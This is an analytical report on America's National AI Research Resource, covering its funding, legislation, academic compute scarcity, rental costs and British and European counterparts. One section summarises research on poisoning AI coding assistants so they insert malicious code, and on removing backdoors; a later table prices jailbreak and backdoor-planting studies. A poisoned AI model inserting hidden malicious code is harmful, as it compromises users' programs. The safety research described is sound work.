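Computing time doesn't pay salaries, so a project also needs a grant or some other income. NAIRR's users had funding from 11 federal agencies in 2025. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reported that NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers that April, including some on deepfake detection and other AI subjects. A researcher who lost a grant could keep the GPU-hours but have no staff to use them.

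### Two studies of hidden backdoors

A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR's computers to study whether attackers can manipulate AI coding assistants into adding malicious code to programs that otherwise look normal. The team built MalInstructCoder to test this, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that they found a real risk. An attacker who corrupts an assistant doesn't need to break into each program separately, because the assistant adds the malicious code to its users' programs.

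The general idea behind this risk, which NSF calls new, dates back to at least 2019, when TrojAI began looking for backdoors. But a coding assistant can spread the damage much further than a poisoned classifier of street signs. NSF does not give the attacks' success rate, which a company would need to know before deciding how much checking its programmers should do.

Jeff Bilmes of the University of Washington led a project on removing backdoors. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* reports the project's main finding. The pre-training objective is the goal that a model learns to meet in its first and longest stage of training, such as matching pictures to captions. A repair that works on a model trained with one objective may fail on a model trained with another, so a buyer who does not know how a model was trained may not know whether a repair will work.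 This fits TrojAI's experience that detectors were very sensitive to the details of training.

Other NAIRR projects could help professional model testers. A group at the University of Utah is studying how accurate and robust language models remain after compression. CAISSI faced the same issue when it tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, will give scientists white-box access to very large models, letting them examine and alter the models' internal calculations without needing their own supercomputer.

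### An operations centre without its own supercomputer budget

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In 2025 NSF asked for proposals to run a permanent operations centre, and on 1 September 2026 it announced the winner. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and Frank Würthwein directs it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The centre will run the website, coordinate the organisations that provide computers and data, train users, and move the useful parts of the pilot into a lasting programme. It will spend much of its first two years setting up the rules and a single website, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*.

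Sources disagree on the budget. Tech Brew reported in 2025 that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years, or up to $175 million in total. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a company blog post, gives the award as $35 million. NSF's September announcement does not mention a sum. The lower total seems more likely, because $35 million a year would be a seventh of the $249 million that the NSF office responsible for NAIRR spent on all its programmes in 2025 (NSF 2026). Spread over five years, $35 million is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought the operator would need.

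| Part of the plan | Task force's proposal, 2023 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | No act; the order that created the pilot is revoked |
| Operator | $55 million to $65 million a year | $7 million or $35 million a year, depending on the source |
| Computers, data and software | $750 million every two years | Existing federal machines, some extra chips and private contributions |
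| Regional computing | Not a separate item | $100 million for hubs, whose partners supply the computers |

The largest gap is in funding for equipment. NSF announced the regional hubs in August 2026 and will support up to ten at first. It will pay for coordination, training and new courses, while states, universities, companies and charities pool the money for equipment. This could work well in a state with a rich university and a willing government, but poorer regions, which have the greatest need, will find it harder to raise their share.

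The Texas centre is building a bigger public machine, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, under a separate budget. The total cost is about $457 million, and the centre expects to open it in the 2027 fiscal year. NAIRR users already have access to its first phase, a system called Vista. The full facility could replace much of the computing power that NAIRR lost with Summit, but only if NSF reserves a good share of it for AI projects, since scientists in other fields will want time on it too.

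### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. Representative Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Don Beyer, introduced the current House bill in March 2025, and two senators from each party introduced a Senate bill on 29 April 2026. The Senate bill would make NAIRR a permanent part of NSF, run by an outside organisation chosen by competition. NAIRR would offer computing, data, training, access to AI models, and AI testbeds developed with NIST, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

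The House version is weaker on testbeds. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), dated 22 June, would require NSF to provide them, but it asks NIST to support NAIRR only "as practicable and appropriate" and does not define a testbed. NSF could meet the requirement with Argonne's collection of chips, without creating anywhere for university researchers to attack AI systems.

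Under the amended bill, NSF's director would have to set up NAIRR only after deciding that the pilot had succeeded. The director could charge fees, though there would have to be a free tier, and the operator would have to publish an annual performance report. The bill does not authorise a specific sum, so it would not fill the gap in funding for equipment.

Its rules on access are fairly generous to public bodies and strict with private companies.

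| Person | Could they use NAIRR under the House text? |
|---|---|
| Foreign doctoral student at an American university | Yes, if based in the United States |
| Tester at CAISSI or scientist at Oak Ridge | Yes |
| Researcher at a small company with a federal research grant | Yes |
| Researcher at a small company with only private investors | No, unless officials add a new category |
| Engineer at a large AI developer | No, unless officials add a new category |
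| Researcher at a university in Canada | No |

The text also bars any organisation that operates in a "foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China and Russia. Read literally, this could shut out every researcher at an American university that runs a campus in China. The operator's staff would have to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents.

According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills in a single session in June, including some on access to research resources. The CREATE AI Act was probably one of them, since the committee had prepared its new text only days earlier. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped to combine several of the committee's bills for a vote in December. If Congress does not pass the act before its term ends in January, the act will lapse along with the bills on testing. NSF can keep running NAIRR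 without a law, as it has since 2024, but a later director could close it just as easily.

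## The case for public computing power and data

NSF has kept NAIRR going for nearly three years without a law authorizing it, so its supporters still have to explain why taxpayers should pay for researchers' computers. They argue that important AI research, including much of the work on how systems fail, needs computing power and data that few people outside the large companies have. They also argue that the market pays too little for some of this work, above all security testing and independent checking, and that a shared public resource fills the gap better than research grants or free credits from companies.

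### How many chips academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the computing they could use. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only four desktop chips in one machine. The sample was small and recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, so frustrated researchers may have been more likely to answer.

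A larger survey found the same inequality. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports how many GPUs were available to 229 natural language processing researchers in universities and companies. About 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than 100 each, and together they had about 86% of all the GPUs in the survey.

Some universities have bought their own chips. Harvard bought 384 Nvidia H100s in 2023, and a year later Princeton announced 300 and the University of Texas at Austin 600, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. At about that time, xAI was training its Grok model on 100,000 of them.

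The newest evidence suggests that the gap is growing. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the computing used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. Research spending at American computing departments also rose, but in the latest year the growth came from the richest departments. Spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but hardly changed at the 25th. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey for the number of chips per academic, so there may be no more recent count.

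Industry now produces more than 90% of notable frontier models, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by the consultancy BCG.

### Do chips hold researchers back?

One large survey suggests that AI researchers have bigger problems than scarce chips. *Resource Democratization* reports that the more than 500 researchers surveyed worried more about talent and data than about computing power, with few differences between universities and companies. According to CSET's summary of its survey, researchers also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing power. However, academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for computing power was growing faster than their access to it.

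Universities also still publish a lot of research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies. Both groups averaged about eight papers per institution.

These findings don't refute the premise, because researchers tend to choose projects that fit their equipment. Somebody with four GPUs can write a good paper every year and never consider an experiment that needs 400. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, only 17% trained language models from scratch, all of them small, although most respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the related argument that the organisations with the computing power decide what gets built and evaluated. On this view, a shortage of chips changes the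 questions academics ask more than the number of papers they write. This is a serious problem in security research, where the neglected questions may be the ones that companies would rather not ask.

### A year of NAIRR and one training run

NSF's headline totals for NAIRR cover projects and people, not hours of computing, so comparing NAIRR with a company requires an estimate of those hours. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) recommends that operators of shared public computers publish how much of the computers' capacity people use, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

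In January 2026, the machines NAIRR listed included about 1,360 H100-generation chips. If these chips ran nonstop and were used only for NAIRR, they would supply 1,360 × 8,760, or about 11.9 million, GPU-hours a year. xAI's 100,000 chips would supply as much in 119 hours, or about five days. The true gap is larger because other scientists also use NAIRR's machines.

A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. All of NAIRR's chips together would take two years and four months, and no other project could use them during that time.

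Testing an existing model takes far less computing power. Suppose a team tests how well five open-weight models resist 30 published jailbreaks, combining each jailbreak with 300 harmful requests and trying every combination three times on each model. That makes 135,000 attempts. If each GPU handles about 31 attempts an hour, as the speed of Oak Ridge's Photon suggests, the study takes about 4,300 GPU-hours. An academic with four GPUs would need 45 days of uninterrupted use, far longer than the typical few days. NAIRR's estimated yearly total would cover more than 2,700 such studies.

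Public computing therefore makes the most difference to projects too big for a university laboratory and tiny by a company's standards.

### What different kinds of security research need

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones are expensive to run. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open models will not give everyone access to AI unless governments also fund the computers to run and adapt them. More computing power would not solve the separate problem of closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot download.

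| Research | What it takes | Can a public computer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying 30 known jailbreaks on five open-weight models | About 4,300 GPU-hours | Yes |
| Planting backdoors in a small model, over 200 short training runs | About 1,600 GPU-hours | Yes |
| Training a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch | About 15,000 GPU-hours | Yes |
| Checking whether a hospital's model leaks patients' records | Modest computing, and the records | Only with a secure room for the data |
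| Attacking the safeguards of a closed model | A paid account that the company does not suspend | No |
| Examining the internal calculations of a closed model | The company's consent | No |

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that eight of Nvidia's A100 chips would need 77 days to reproduce the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model.

Outsiders usually pay to query a company's closed models and never see the models themselves. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, notes that this limits the kinds of research they can do. Researchers inside a company, as interns or partners, may have thousands of GPUs but cannot always publish what they find.

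Even a government can be refused access to AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has a large budget and years of experience, yet in September 2026 it wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. By October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, was confident this would continue, but said a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

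University researchers have less leverage over companies than governments do. The Senate's 2024 proposal for a subsidised testbed at the NSA took this into account by making companies' consent part of the design.

Researchers can partly substitute open-weight models for closed ones. Open models trail the best closed models by several months in hacking ability, so an attack that depends on a model's general abilities may become possible with an open model soon after it does with a closed one. But studying open models cannot show whether a company's private filters work, since those filters are not in the weights.

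### Why companies underpay for checking

A security test often helps people who did not pay for it. Suppose a study of a flaw in a widely used open-weight model costs $50,000, and the warning is worth $20,000 to each of ten hospitals that use the model. The study is worth $200,000 in total, but no hospital would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay. The developer may not pay either, because it gives the model away and could be harmed by the publicity.

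The American government's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards, for which Z.ai had published no results, fit this pattern. So do TrojAI's publicly funded models, which many other researchers now use. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that industry's dominance has already affected what safety researchers choose to study.

Companies already pay for some security work. They employ red teams and hire firms such as Irregular, and those that signed the White House accord have agreed to work with outside auditors. A company has good reason to pay for tests that protect its own product, especially if it can keep the results private, but much less reason to pay for published comparisons with its competitors or research on weaknesses in everyone's models. Public money is easiest to justify for those comparisons and that research, though it is hard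 to say how large the shortfall in private funding is.

### Grants, credits or a shared machine

A government that accepts the first two premises could give researchers grants to rent computers. The main drawback is that renting can cost much more than buying. Khandelwal and colleagues report that in 2024 a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Spread over every hour of the five years, that is at most $0.57 per GPU-hour to buy and about $1.86 to rent.

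The purchase price excludes electricity, space and staff, and a machine that is idle half the time costs twice as much per useful hour as one in constant use. Even so, at these prices and before running costs, owning the chips is cheaper than renting them if they are busy more than about a third of the time. A national resource with a queue of users should manage that more easily than a single laboratory.

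The jailbreak study would cost about $8,000 at Amazon's reserved price, and probably more for a team that rents for only a few weeks. That is not a large grant, so for small projects the difficulty of getting the money is a stronger argument for public computing than the price difference. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year and that applicants' success rate fell from 26% to 19%. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) adds that grants rarely cover the fees companies charge to query their models, although these fees serve the same purpose as other computing costs.

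Sharing a machine does not guarantee fair access. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of NSF's national computers and received roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that applying takes staff and free time, which poorer institutions lack. Short start-up requests, such as NAIRR's, reduce that burden but do not remove it.

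### Data, privacy and secure rooms

If researchers are right that data limits them more than chips do, the case for public data deserves more attention than it usually gets. Companies hold large private datasets, while universities have to ask permission to use data or rely on what the government publishes.

Much federal data, such as the Census of Agriculture, is already open, but somebody still has to make it usable by putting the files into a common format, explaining what each column means and correcting the errors. NSF has one programme to make existing scientific datasets more useful for AI research and another for national data systems, and MeriTalk reports that NAIRR's new operations centre will work with both.

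Health, tax and school records are harder to share, because people can often be identified even after their names are removed. In an area of 10,000 residents, two sexes and 80 years of possible birth dates give about 58,400 combinations (2 × 80 × 365), so the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is about e^(−10,000/58,400), or 84%. Anyone who knows a neighbour's date of birth could probably pick out that neighbour's medical record. Releasing only the year of birth protects patients but makes the data unsuitable for studying newborns.

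Secure rooms, like the sealed systems of NAIRR's secure track, avoid this trade-off because the records can stay detailed. They also matter for adversarial evaluation. A red team testing whether a hospital's model reveals who was in its training data needs the real list of patients to check its guesses. Hidden test data, such as NIST's blind datasets, needs similar protection. But each request takes up the time of the people who guard the room.

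### Britain's and Europe's public computers

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is much larger than NAIRR. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia superchips in Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn at Cambridge. Isambard-AI alone could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year, four times the estimate for NAIRR. The government wants to expand AIRR to 20 times its early 2025 size by 2030.

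The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, buys and runs a network of public computers in Europe with its member countries. The network had 30,324 GPUs in January 2026, many of them older models, and another 27,104 were expected soon, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). Scientists also use the computers for work other than AI. The EU is setting up 19 AI factories around them to offer computing time, data, training and advice.

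| | Britain's AIRR | Europe's AI factories |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest route | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours for newcomers | 5,000 GPU-hours for small companies, in two working days |
| Largest award | 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | 2.4 million GPU-hours, for industry |
| Main route for academics | Review by fellow applicants, then a partial lottery | Expert review, with access within a month |
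| Price | Free, with limits on the subsidy to companies | Free |
| Priority for AI safety research | None in the main 2026 call | None, though cybersecurity is a favoured sector |

In its main 2026 call, AIRR offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. According to the UK government's *AI open access call*, each applicant reviewed up to five rival proposals, and a partial lottery helped choose among the good ones. The priorities were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. To fit these priorities, a team studying jailbreaks would have had to describe its work as a new tool for discovery. The smaller route for newcomers, which supports tests of new algorithms and code, would suit the 4,300-hour study better.

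Security does have a place in AIRR. A UK government (2025) call named defence and national security among its priorities, and the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* lists AI security among the machine's uses. The government also promised its own AI safety institute priority access when it announced the resource in 2023. Independent researchers have no such promise, and under the 2026 rules officials can pause anyone's access for urgent national needs.

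Europe makes access easiest for companies. A start-up can get its first 5,000 hours without competition, while academics apply to a separate call that EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) describes as focused on "ethical" AI. Reviewers judge excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan, so a safety project competes with every other use of AI in science. *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists awards of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours on this route. An average node has nearly four GPUs, so this is roughly 77,000 to 350,000 GPU-hours, ample for most security research. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* say that British researchers can apply too.

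The first evaluation of AIRR, by the consultants London Economics, was favourable. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects, and that about two-fifths of users said the resource had led to new innovations, products or services. The last figure relies on users' own judgements of something they received free, so it probably overstates the benefits. The evaluation also found that demand had begun to strain capacity as the government gave computing time to technology start-ups, which will make it harder for researchers outside favoured subjects to get access.

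In a separate forecast that warrants caution, the consultancy Technopolis puts current demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand. Running nonstop, Isambard-AI would supply little more than 0.1% of 33 billion hours. The 15% may describe only the survey's respondents, since users of the national machines were more likely than others to take part.

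### Objections to public computing

Some critics think public computing would mostly enrich the companies it is meant to counterbalance. This is true if the government buys cloud time from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but public ownership cuts out the cloud company's margin. Georgia Tech's new Nexus supercomputer, built with $20 million from NSF, reserves at least 90% of its capacity for researchers across the country, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*.

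But public machines still contain chips from Nvidia, AMD or Intel, so ownership reduces the dependence without ending it. Europe's next step may increase it. The EU wants industry to build up to seven "gigafactories" with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors, and has signed letters of intent with three American chipmakers, according to Qazinform's *EU opens race to build next generation AI Gigafactories*. Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) reports that EuroHPC and the member countries will buy time on these centres rather than own them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends open standards and software that can be moved between machines, which would at least let public users leave an expensive supplier.

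The objection about scale is harder to answer. If companies' training runs kept doubling every five months, they would grow about 4,000-fold in the five years that Britain has allowed for its twentyfold expansion. No public programme now planned can keep pace with that, so supporters who promise an academic rival to the frontier models are promising too much. Public machines can still test and attack existing models, and they can train useful models below the frontier. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) gives two examples: the BigScience project, which used computing time donated by the French government, and Switzerland's Apertus, which was trained with the help of the national supercomputing centre. Such models could be valuable to security researchers, because TrojAI showed that the details of training strongly affect the detection of backdoors, and companies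 seldom publish those details.

Someone could also use public computing power to do harm, for example by stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model. A public resource probably adds little to this danger, since the same person could rent a few thousand GPU-hours for the price of a used car without explaining the project to reviewers. NAIRR requires researchers to publish their results, and AIRR scores applicants on how they will manage ethical risks. A more realistic worry is that a legitimate project will publish a working attack before anyone can fix the weakness. Reviewers could reduce that risk by asking for a disclosure plan before they award computing time.

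Companies already give computing away, and the sums are growing. In October 2026 Antena 3's *O companie nuă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico, reported that a new company, National Compute, planned to donate $100 million in credits to the White House's Genesis Mission. That is more than all the contributions with a stated value in NAIRR's pilot combined. Credits can also pay for queries to closed models, which a public supercomputer cannot provide.

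Company contributions are less dependable as the main source of support. Three cloud companies' offers to NAIRR were paused by January 2026, and the National Compute gift is for scientific discovery, not for testing AI. A researcher who uses a company's credits to look for flaws in that company's model also needs the company to keep providing them after a result that embarrasses it.
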